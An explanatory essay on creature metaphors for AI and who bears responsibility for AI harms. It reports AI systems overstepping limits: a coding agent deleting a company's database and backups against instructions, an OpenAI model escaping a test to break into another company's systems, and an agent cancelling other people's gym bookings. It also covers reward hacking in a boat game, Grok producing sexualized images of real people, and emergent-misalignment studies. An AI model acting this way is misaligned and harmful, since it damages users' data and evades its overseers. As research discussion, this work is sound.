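# Monster metaphors for AI and the responsibility of its developers

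## What the monster images are and what is in dispute

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Jewish legend, a summoned demon or, since 2022, the shoggoth, a shapeless beast from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. These creature images present AI as a living or summoned being that acts for itself. Critics object that these images draw attention away from the companies that build and sell AI, and so make it harder to hold those companies to account. Defenders reply that the images fit because trained systems do things that nobody designed them to do, and some add that the old stories were always about the maker's guilt. The dispute bears on who should pay when an AI system does damage and what rules its makers should have to follow.

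An accident in April 2026 can be described in two ways. One description is that a rogue AI agent wiped out a small company's entire database in nine seconds and then confessed. The other is that Anthropic trained, tested and released the language model Claude Opus 4.6, the software firm Cursor offered a coding agent that ran on it, and a customer lost its database to a single command.

Both sentences describe the same event. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The first sentence follows the headlines of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. It leaves out how people had set up the systems around the model, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, emphasized more than the model itself. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database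 (and its backups)* reported that the cloud provider, Railway, let one command erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens had permissions broad enough for an agent working in a test environment to reach the production environment.

The second version leaves out the strange part. Crane was using the agent for a routine task, nobody at any of the companies told it to delete anything, and the deletion went against its instructions, according to the text it produced afterwards. Railway and Crane later said that the data had been recovered. The second version also omits Railway, but it names two of the parties who might be held responsible for the loss. Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains the model. Cursor is a deployer, a company that uses a model or offers it to others. One company can be both.

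### Four creatures and their makers

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living being, recoils from it and abandons it. The creature goes on to commit murders that Victor cannot stop. Readers disagree over whether Victor's fault lay in making the creature or in deserting it. Writers often compare the story with AI. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, and Luzzi (2026), in *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, did so within eleven days of each other in November 2026.

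A golem, in Jewish folklore, is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words. In the best-known story, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes one to defend the city's Jews and has to pull the name of God out of its mouth to stop it. In another tale, a rabbi from Chełm, in Poland, has a golem servant that keeps growing. He tricks it into bending down so that he can undo the spell, and the clay falls and crushes him.

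The demon image is part of the debate largely because of Elon Musk, who told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey 2014). He then described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but can't. In the longer transcript from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Musk says just before the demon remark that he leans towards "regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level".

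Lovecraft's shoggoths, from the novella *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), are masses of jelly that change shape to suit the task. An ancient alien race, the Elder Things, made them as slaves, and some of them rebelled. Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces how AI researchers came to use the creature as a joke and then more seriously. At the end of December 2022, a Twitter user, TetraspaceWest, posted a crude drawing of two shoggoths. One represented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and the other, wearing a smiley mask, represented the same model after the extra training that makes it agreeable.

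In each of these plots, someone made the being or summoned it. A summoner doesn't build the demon but only lets it in, so in this respect the image is a poor match for a company that builds its own product.

### How a language model comes into use

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies do not write its behavior line by line, as they would with older software, but they do take a long series of decisions, roughly in this order:

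1. The developer's staff choose the data, mostly vast amounts of text and computer code. They also choose the objective, which is the score that training has to improve. At first this is simply how well the model predicts the next fragment of a text.
2. In training, computers run the model over the data, compare its predictions with the real text and adjust billions of internal numbers, the weights, so that the error shrinks a little each time. Staff set the size of the model and the computing budget. Nobody writes the weights, and nobody can yet reliably read off from them what the model will do in a given situation.
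3. Fine-tuning turns the raw predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on sample conversations and tasks. In a stage with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (the drawing of the shoggoths abbreviates it as RLHF), people also judge the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. Staff write the samples and the guidelines for the judges. How the model extends these to a case that no judge ever saw is, again, something nobody writes.
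4. Staff test the model. They decide what to look for, how long to look and which results would hold up a release. Tests can only sample the situations that the model will meet.
5. The developer or a deployer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of every conversation, and decides which tools, accounts and passwords the model may use.
6. Managers decide on the release: when, to whom, and with which filters in place.
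7. Afterwards the companies monitor what happens, closely or hardly at all. They can change the prompt, retrain the model or withdraw it.

People make choices at every step, but the model's behavior forms during training and fine-tuning, in weights that no person wrote. Emergent behavior is behavior that arises this way, without anyone specifying or intending it. It can still be foreseeable. A company can have good reason to expect that a model with access to live data will eventually damage some of it, even though no employee could predict when or by which command.

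Even within a single step, outputs also vary in how far they stray from the decision behind them. Two episodes at xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, show the range. In February 2025 Grok briefly held back answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval. In that case Grok did more or less what the new instruction said. Five months later Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. According to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), the company attributed this to an update meant to make the chatbot function more like a human, so on its account staff wrote the update but not the posts.

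### Three kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. Causal responsibility is the factual question of whose act or failure to act contributed to the harm. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and it normally requires that they could understand what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Legal liability concerns whom a court can order to pay or to change their conduct. The law has its own criteria for this, and in some fields people must pay even if they were not careless.

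A later case at xAI shows how the three differ. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it returned sexualized images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The causal chain includes the users who typed the requests, the model that generated the images, and the company that built the model and connected it to X.

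The model belongs in the chain, but there is little reason to think it can deserve blame. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. Their review finds no strong evidence that current systems have the forms of agency people ascribe to them. Reuters, CNBC and other outlets nonetheless ran headlines saying Grok had "apologized", which Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticized. A user had asked the chatbot for that apology, while xAI itself had stayed silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026).

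Plaintiffs disagree in court about whether users or xAI should be held responsible for what Grok produces. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a man in South Carolina in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the theory that the company was responsible. The same month, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Stanciuc (2026) describes her case in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* as a test of an AI firm's liability for its outputs. One can believe that a user who asks for such an image bears the most moral guilt and still want the court to order xAI to act, because only the company can change what Grok gives the next user.

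### Two claims that can both be true

The first disputed claim is that creature images hide decisions. Garzón's *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026) calls Frankenstein's monster a convenient story that distracts us from the doctor. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) argues more broadly that mythological language about AI misdirects public concern and derails law and policy. The worry is displacement of responsibility, a shift of blame or liability from the people who made or deployed a system to the system itself or to someone else.

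The second claim is that creature images describe real behavior that nobody intended. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, start from the PocketOS deletion and two other cases. In one, an OpenAI model being tested for hacking skills escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. In the other, an agent told to book a place in a full gym class worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. Each system completed its task in a way that its users or developers did not want. They use the image of the genie, and count the golem as a kind of genie, because such a creature grants a wish as worded and the wisher regrets it.

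Both claims can be true, because an image can match the machine well and still lead its audience to overlook the people responsible for it. The PocketOS story supports the claim about accuracy, since nobody planned the deletion. It at least makes the other claim plausible, since a reader who stops at the word "rogue" will never ask about the backups. Freire and colleagues offer a plainer term that allows for both points, "agentic tool", meaning a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives, limits and conditions of use.

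Real conflict begins when either side takes its argument further. Some critics write as if explaining the mechanism settled the matter. Sinha calls a language model a probabilistic text-prediction engine, which is a fair description of how it produces text but leaves open whether its makers can tell what it will do once it has the password to a database. The other side can easily move from "nobody wrote this behavior" to "nobody has to answer for it", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because many people in the seven stages above could have chosen differently.

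### Creature images and anthropomorphic language

The experimental evidence on whether creature images shift blame has a gap. Most of the relevant experiments are about anthropomorphic language, which gives AI human traits such as wanting, deciding or lying. This category is far wider than creature images. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That wording is anthropomorphic but does not describe the agent as a monster.

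Not all the monsters are very human. Frankenstein's creature talks and pleads its case, but the shoggoth is meant to look alien. The meme's creator told the New York Times that it stands for "something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and that the comparison doesn't have to imply that the model is evil or sentient (interview excerpted in O'Toole 2024, *Meme in AI*). Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism from animism, the attribution of life or spirit to things, and note that people can treat a river or a machine as alive without giving it a human psychology. The demon and the shoggoth are closer to animism than to anthropomorphism.

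Results about agentive framing, in which the AI is the grammatical doer of the action ("the AI recommended"), may not carry over to monster metaphors. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment on agentive framing by Petersen and Almor, who found that presenting an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. The effect may well hold for golems and demons too, perhaps more strongly, or the memory of Victor Frankenstein may lead readers to hold the maker responsible. A study by Hoes and Gilardi, also in the review, is closer to the monster images. It found that people who read accounts of AI as a threat to human existence grew more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. The study measured their worry but not whom they would blame.

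## The view that creature talk hides the company

The complaint is older than chatbots. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. The abstract lists four barriers: "many hands", bugs, blaming the computer, and companies that own software without liability for it. "Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a program that no one of them seems answerable for what it does. Nissenbaum returned to the problem, this time in machine learning, in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), written with Cooper, Moss and colleagues.

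Today's critics focus mainly on the barrier of blaming the computer. They argue that some ways of talking make this blame feel natural, and that companies benefit from it. Most of them write about anthropomorphic language in general and mention monsters only in passing. Their reasoning also applies readily to creature images, since a demon with its own purposes is even easier to blame than a chatbot that "helps".

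### How the company drops out of the story

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, who studies how people use computers, object to sentences that put the automated system "in the driver's seat". Their 2026 paper, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, gives examples that look harmless. One is "the model creates realistic video". Another says that AI systems need more electricity each year, which leaves out the people who built the data centers. Freire and colleagues offer a linguistic reason why such sentences might matter. A verb assigns roles to the nouns around it, and a verb like "says" gives its subject the role of an agent, someone who acts on purpose. They caution that the grammar may strengthen a tendency to see a mind in the machine without causing it.

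When the system is the subject of a sentence, there is no obvious place for the people who chose the data, the objective and the release date. Inie, Bender and Zukerman develop this point in a 2026 article in the journal First Monday, which Glessmer (2026) summarizes in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. They sort anthropomorphic wording into eight categories, including verbs of thinking and feeling, job titles such as "tutor", and biological metaphors such as a model that "consumes" data. They write that wording that places agency in a machine often serves "to obfuscate the interests and goals of people".

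A 2018 study shows how many choices can be hidden in this way. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could identify sexual orientation from a photograph of a face with 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They suggested that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) describes the decisions behind those numbers. The photographs came from an American dating site, where users had stated their own orientation. Paid crowd workers checked the photographs for gender and race, because Wang and Kosinski wanted only white faces. The study allowed for two genders and two orientations. Wang and Kosinski then used an existing neural network to turn each face into 4,096 scores and fitted a standard statistical model to them.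 Readers who don't know about these choices see a machine that can perceive what humans can't, rather than a finding about the profile pictures of white people on one website.

Campolo and Crawford call the second version enchanted determinism. This way of talking presents deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as magic beyond present science, yet also as a reliable guide to who people are. They found it in the coverage of AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A Wired reporter called one of its moves beautiful and credited machines with "moments of genius". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later compared the play of a successor program to chess "from another dimension". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimization on a scale no human player could match.

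The critics don't deny that the networks are opaque, and they quote several researchers who admit to not knowing why deep learning works as well as it does. They worry that this admission ends up placing the systems beyond responsibility and liability, with the question "how could we have known?" This is their best point, because managers choose to release a network even though nobody can predict its behavior from its weights. A company that knows it cannot predict its product's behavior knows something important about the product. If it describes this as mystery, it hides its choice to ship something insufficiently tested.

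LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that when people frame AI systems as agents rather than tools, "failures are more easily naturalised", so that harm looks like a natural event and the decisions behind it are harder to see. They point to a change in engineers' vocabulary. When an older, rule-based program did something unintended, engineers said it had a bug, meaning a defect in its logic or specification. Now the usual word is "misaligned", which suggests a mismatch of values between humans and a machine. A sarcastic essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *AIs are scapegoats and it's us who end up bleeding*, comes closest to addressing monster metaphors directly. In its mocking account, cars that hit pedestrians are no longer cases of "under-tested engineering rushed to market" but "ethical lapses from robots gone evil",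 for which the builders deserve only some of the blame.

Mechanical words such as "bug" and "malfunction" can also hide the company. Nissenbaum's 1996 list included bugs because people who accept them as inevitable stop asking who could have prevented one. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) similarly argue that the language of AI safety treats harm from humanlike chatbots as malfunction or user error, and so conceals the business reasons for building chatbots that people get attached to.

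### Distraction and the consciousness shield

Some critics worry mainly that talk of AI as a creature draws attention away from the companies behind it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But in a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they called these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes their view that the harms "follow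 from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

The letter is an awkward case for the displacement argument because it asked AI companies to stop what they were doing. Musk also called for regulatory oversight just before his remark about summoning the demon. Both times, talk of powerful digital minds came with a demand to restrain the people who build them. The four authors objected mainly to the choice of harms, since a public that debates future superminds may have little attention left for present labor practices.

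The word "imagined" has also become harder to defend. Schneier and Raghavan describe an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) excerpts a BBC article from May 2026 in which Bender was still dismissing the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The displacement argument is stronger without this premise. Campolo and Crawford explicitly say that enchantment operates when the systems succeed, and a company has more to answer for if its product really is powerful.

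*Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, by Randima Fernando (2026), a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, takes the argument furthest. Anthropic's researchers found that an internal pattern tied to the concept of fear became more active as prompts to Claude mentioned larger doses of Tylenol. Fernando objects that this is not the same as the model feeling afraid, just as a model that links Paris with food is not hungry. Fernando still expects companies to blur the difference, because a claim of consciousness could be "the ultimate shield against scrutiny, liability, and competition". In Fernando's account, perceived consciousness leads to concern for the AI's welfare, then to personhood and rights, which would in practice protect the data, algorithms and hardware that the company controls.

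That forecast depends on a legislature or court granting the rights, and either could do so while keeping the maker liable. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr thinks a milder version is already happening. Some public figures now talk as if AI were to blame for its own output, and he argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that humanizing the systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility.

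### Do companies mean to do it?

Much of this writing does not separate two claims. The stronger claim is that companies use monster metaphors to escape blame. The weaker is that these metaphors help companies escape blame, regardless of who uses them or why. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still doubt the stronger one.

Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, present the critique of enchanted determinism as showing how people use claims to magic "strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility". Campolo and Crawford themselves are more guarded. They write that such talk often serves the interests of powerful creators, but insist that it isn't reducible to marketing, since experts, critics and the general public all join in. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) similarly notes that supposed critics repeat the makers' grandiose claims, which lets the makers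 say they have built something of great power "over which they have no responsibility or control".

LaCroix and colleagues mostly argue for the weaker claim, although their language suggests the strong view. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a term with a narrow technical definition in a way that evokes its richer everyday meaning, while keeping the option of retreating to the definition. "Agent" is a good example. Google describes its AI agents as having "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". If challenged, an engineer can say that an agent is only a program that repeatedly generates text, calls other software and stores the result until it meets a stopping condition. LaCroix and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity strategic because its effects are foreseeable and incentives reward them. They don't require an intent to deceive, so the term can apply even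 to an engineer who is sincere.

The strong claim needs evidence of intent. Internal emails or instructions to press officers would be enough, as would a consistent pattern of a company calling its product autonomous after an accident and a mere tool when it wants the credit or the profits. Campolo and Crawford, like Fernando, argue from published wording and incentives. These show that a company would gain from the confusion, which is a reason to look for intent but doesn't establish it. Grammar alone doesn't establish it either, because a writer can make a system the subject of a sentence without meaning to protect the company. For example, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, a book chapter on automated decisions that go wrong, begins with the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018 and says that the driving system "failed to recognize a bicyclist, whom it struck and killed".

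The weaker claim does not depend on motives. Supporting it requires experiments showing that readers assign blame differently when the same facts are described in different words.

The cases in which a company's intent to deflect blame is easiest to document often involve no monster metaphor. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes companies' active deflection of blame, through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices, from the way users' anthropomorphism also displaces it. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, give examples of active deflection. OpenAI's chatbot displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which moves the work of checking onto the user. Character.ai, which offers AI companions, reminds users that the AI is not a real person. Critics of anthropomorphic language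 ask for this kind of sober description, but Maitra and colleagues still count it as a way of shifting accountability onto users, because the company has not changed the companion's design.

### Two headlines, rewritten

In January 2026 Newsweek ran the headline "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", which makes Grok the subject of both verbs. A user had prompted the chatbot to apologize. Reuters had asked xAI for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies". According to *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026), Reuters journalists then apparently mistook Grok's post for a fuller statement from xAI, and other outlets adapted the Reuters story. The post said that xAI was reviewing the matter, but this assurance was worthless because Grok had no way of investigating anything.

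With the actors named, the headline might read: "xAI Gives No Explanation After Its Chatbot Makes Sexual Image of Girls for a User".

The rewrite is a large improvement because it makes clear that the company had explained nothing. Readers of the original could think that somebody had admitted fault, and readers of CNBC, which reported that the bot was "fixing" lapses in its safeguards, could think that somebody was dealing with the problem. The writer Parker Molloy reasonably called the original framing "a gift to tech companies". The case supports the weaker claim but not the strong one, since on Ball's account xAI didn't plant the apology and reporters misread it.

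The rewrite names xAI but still no decision, because nobody outside the company could have known that week what its managers and engineers had decided about filters and tests. It also mentions the user, and some readers will look no further for who is responsible. The advice from Inie, Zukerman and Bender has the same weakness. They suggest replacing "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", which puts the students in charge but leaves out OpenAI. Applied to Grok, the same rule yields "a user made a sexual image with Grok", a description that would help xAI in its lawsuit against the man in South Carolina.

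The loss is greater with the other sort of headline. 6abc's headline on the PocketOS accident described a "rogue" agent from Cursor that had gone haywire. A version such as "Cursor Coding Tool Built on Anthropic Model Deletes Customer's Database, With Backups on Same Volume" gives readers two companies to question and a fault to check. But it omits that the tool's instructions were against the deletion, so readers could mistake the accident for an ordinary software failure or the customer's own error. "Rogue" is a poor word because it suggests rebellion, but it does convey that no one had asked for the deletion. Adding "Against Instructions" would restore that fact, though headline writers may object to the extra words. The critics' argument doesn't require leaving them out, and a headline that names the company but omits the unexpected behavior still hides part of what happened.

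### "The bridge collapsed"

An obvious reply is that naming the AI as the proximate cause of a harm, the last one before it, does not deny that someone built the AI. People say that a bridge collapsed without meaning to excuse the engineer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that with ordinary machines, people usually hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. Some experimental evidence also supports this reply. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) held developers causally responsible even when they gave the AI a leading part in the events.

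Critics can answer that the verbs differ. "Collapse" describes something that happens to a bridge, whereas "decide", "lie" and "apologize" describe things that only a being with some control over its conduct can do. As LaCroix and colleagues point out, an agent in everyday use is typically someone who bears moral responsibility. A sentence with one of these verbs therefore presents its subject as the culprit, while "the bridge collapsed" leaves open who is to blame. This answer is right, but it applies to fewer sentences than the critics usually claim. "The agent deleted the database" is closer to "the storm destroyed the pier", which gives a cause without assigning blame. The argument applies strongly to "went rogue" and to Grok's apology, but only weakly to "the model creates realistic video".

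Critics of this view also argue that responsibility depends more on rules and routines than on wording. When a bridge falls, investigators know whom to ask, because an engineer signed the drawings and an inspector passed the structure. AI has few such routines. An AI engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* found it "difficult to point the finger at someone" and call that person accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, citing Nissenbaum, warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". If that is the problem, wording is at most a secondary cause, and most of the harm comes from the number of people involved and the lack of rules. Wording could still matter more while the rules are unwritten. People can safely say "the bridge collapsed" because the law has long held engineers responsible for bridges, but AI has no such settled rule, which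 is why Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) raises concerns about human-like terms in policy documents.

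## The view that creature images describe behavior nobody designed

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies these critics have in mind, wants people to use the word "creature". He gave a speech in October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). As a child, he said, he feared that shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures that meant him harm, but when he turned on the light he found clothes on a chair, or a lampshade. He thinks the opposite has happened with AI. People look at the systems of 2025 and find "true creatures", while others spend large sums to persuade them that the systems are only tools, like the pile of clothes.

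Clark told his audience that they were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". One reason he gave was that engineers grow AI systems more than they make them. They set up the right conditions, and the result is more complex than anything they could have designed. He also pointed to surprising behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, recorded a jump in signs of "situational awareness". The model sometimes seemed to act as if it knew that it was a tool. Clark compared this to a hammer coming off a factory line and saying that it is a hammer.

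In the discussion afterwards, people asked whether Clark's argument depended on AI being sentient. He answered at the top of the published text that this was "not load-bearing at all". He wrote that even if the behavior was a kind of play-acting, his fears and policy ideas would stay the same, because something complicated is happening inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict.

Clark was less careful in the speech itself. He said he was sure that the pile of clothes "is coming to life", and that an increasingly self-aware system will "surely" end up thinking about how it might want to be designed. At least one admirer took this literally. *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that AI systems are becoming self-aware and "that is a fact", a claim that Clark says he does not need.

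### Grown, not made

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, build on the same contrast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that they compare engineers with parents. Parents know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behavior, and engineers, they say, understand a model's weights hardly any better. The book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, adds that AI systems violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

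Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclude that the companies are less responsible. They worry about future systems smarter than all of humanity, not present chatbots, and believe that if any company builds one with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They therefore want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to such a system. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) points out that leading figures in the industry have also said they fear extinction, while their companies continue the work.

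Kraus objects that the book relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection, which favored survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. No engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI engineers can pause training, check its progress, try clever test cases and change what they don't like. Kraus uses this point against the prediction of doom, but it also helps correct the impression that the word "grown" can give. Farmers and vaccine makers also grow what they sell, and people still hold them responsible for it.

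### How a score leaves behavior open

The claim that nobody designed the behavior means that engineers choose the average score a model is trained to maximize but leave its weights to the training. That score can fail to settle what the model does. It may measure the wrong thing, so that behavior nobody wanted gets the highest score. Or it may measure the right thing on the training examples but leave behavior on new examples open, because models with many different weights can score nearly the same in training and then behave differently on new examples.

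Clark's own example, the boat, is a case of measuring the wrong thing. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described it in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), when both worked at OpenAI. They were training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn points. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress. The OpenAI team assumed the score would still reflect the aim.

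Instead of finishing the boat race, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a boat that finishes the course collects 4,000 points along the way, while each ten-second lap of the lagoon earns 300. After 14 laps, or two minutes and twenty seconds, the circling boat has 4,200 points and is still scoring, though nothing has malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus that helps a learner towards the real goal, and explains that this bonus changed which strategy was best.

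The problem extends beyond one badly laid-out game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a substitute score unhackable if raising it can never lower the score on the true aim. The paper proves that when a learner may use any strategy, including randomized ones, no substitute is unhackable except in trivial cases, such as a constant score, which gives the learner nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable substitutes exist if the designers restrict the learner to a limited set of strategies.

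Clark's account of the boat has also changed. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote "We assumed" about the score and called the problem a misspecified reward. They suggested remedies, such as having the program imitate human players or having people rate its attempts, and thought a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. In his 2025 speech, Clark says the boat is "willing to keep setting itself on fire" to reach "its goal", and he doesn't mention the team's assumption. One of the designers is now describing a design mistake as if it were a stubborn creature. This supports the critics better than most of their own examples, though Clark does mention a "confusing reward function" when he goes on to say that language models have the same problem.

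### Bad code and a villain

Anyone who had studied the layout of the targets could have predicted that the boat would circle. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues found a much stranger case by accident. They reported it in February 2025 and later in *Nature*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for something ordinary, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans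 and advice to a user fed up with a husband to poison him.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the team found this. They asked the model to rate the security of its own code, and it answered 15 out of 100. It rated its alignment with human values at 40. That made them curious, and Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. The alarming answers came only when the team asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. On a larger set of questions, 5.9% of the answers were misaligned.

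*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So flawed code alone does not produce the malicious behavior. It seems to matter that the assistant slips the flaws in unasked. Betley's team also tested jailbroken models, which had been trained not to refuse harmful requests. These gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code, which suggests that the insecure code did more than remove the safeguards.

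Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other fields. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misbehavior, while the correct sets did not. After training on the incorrect car maintenance advice, the model told a user who needed money to rob a bank. The researchers then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into patterns, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models improved their behavior. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment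 caused by the insecure code.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A model learns to imitate many characters while learning to predict text, and each fine-tuning example pushes it towards the sort of character who would have written it. Someone who hides security holes in other people's code is probably malicious or incompetent, whereas someone who writes faulty code on request is being helpful. This fits the result of the control with educational code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced the patterns responsible for emergent misalignment in four open models to web documents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

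Other researchers reject this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. The closer the question, the worse the later answer, with an average correlation of -0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. Distance made no difference when they told a model to play an evil character, so they doubt that fine-tuning works by switching characters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

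Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the cause "remains contested" because each theory rests on different models and data. They add that the measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. There is also some doubt about how often this would happen outside a laboratory. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

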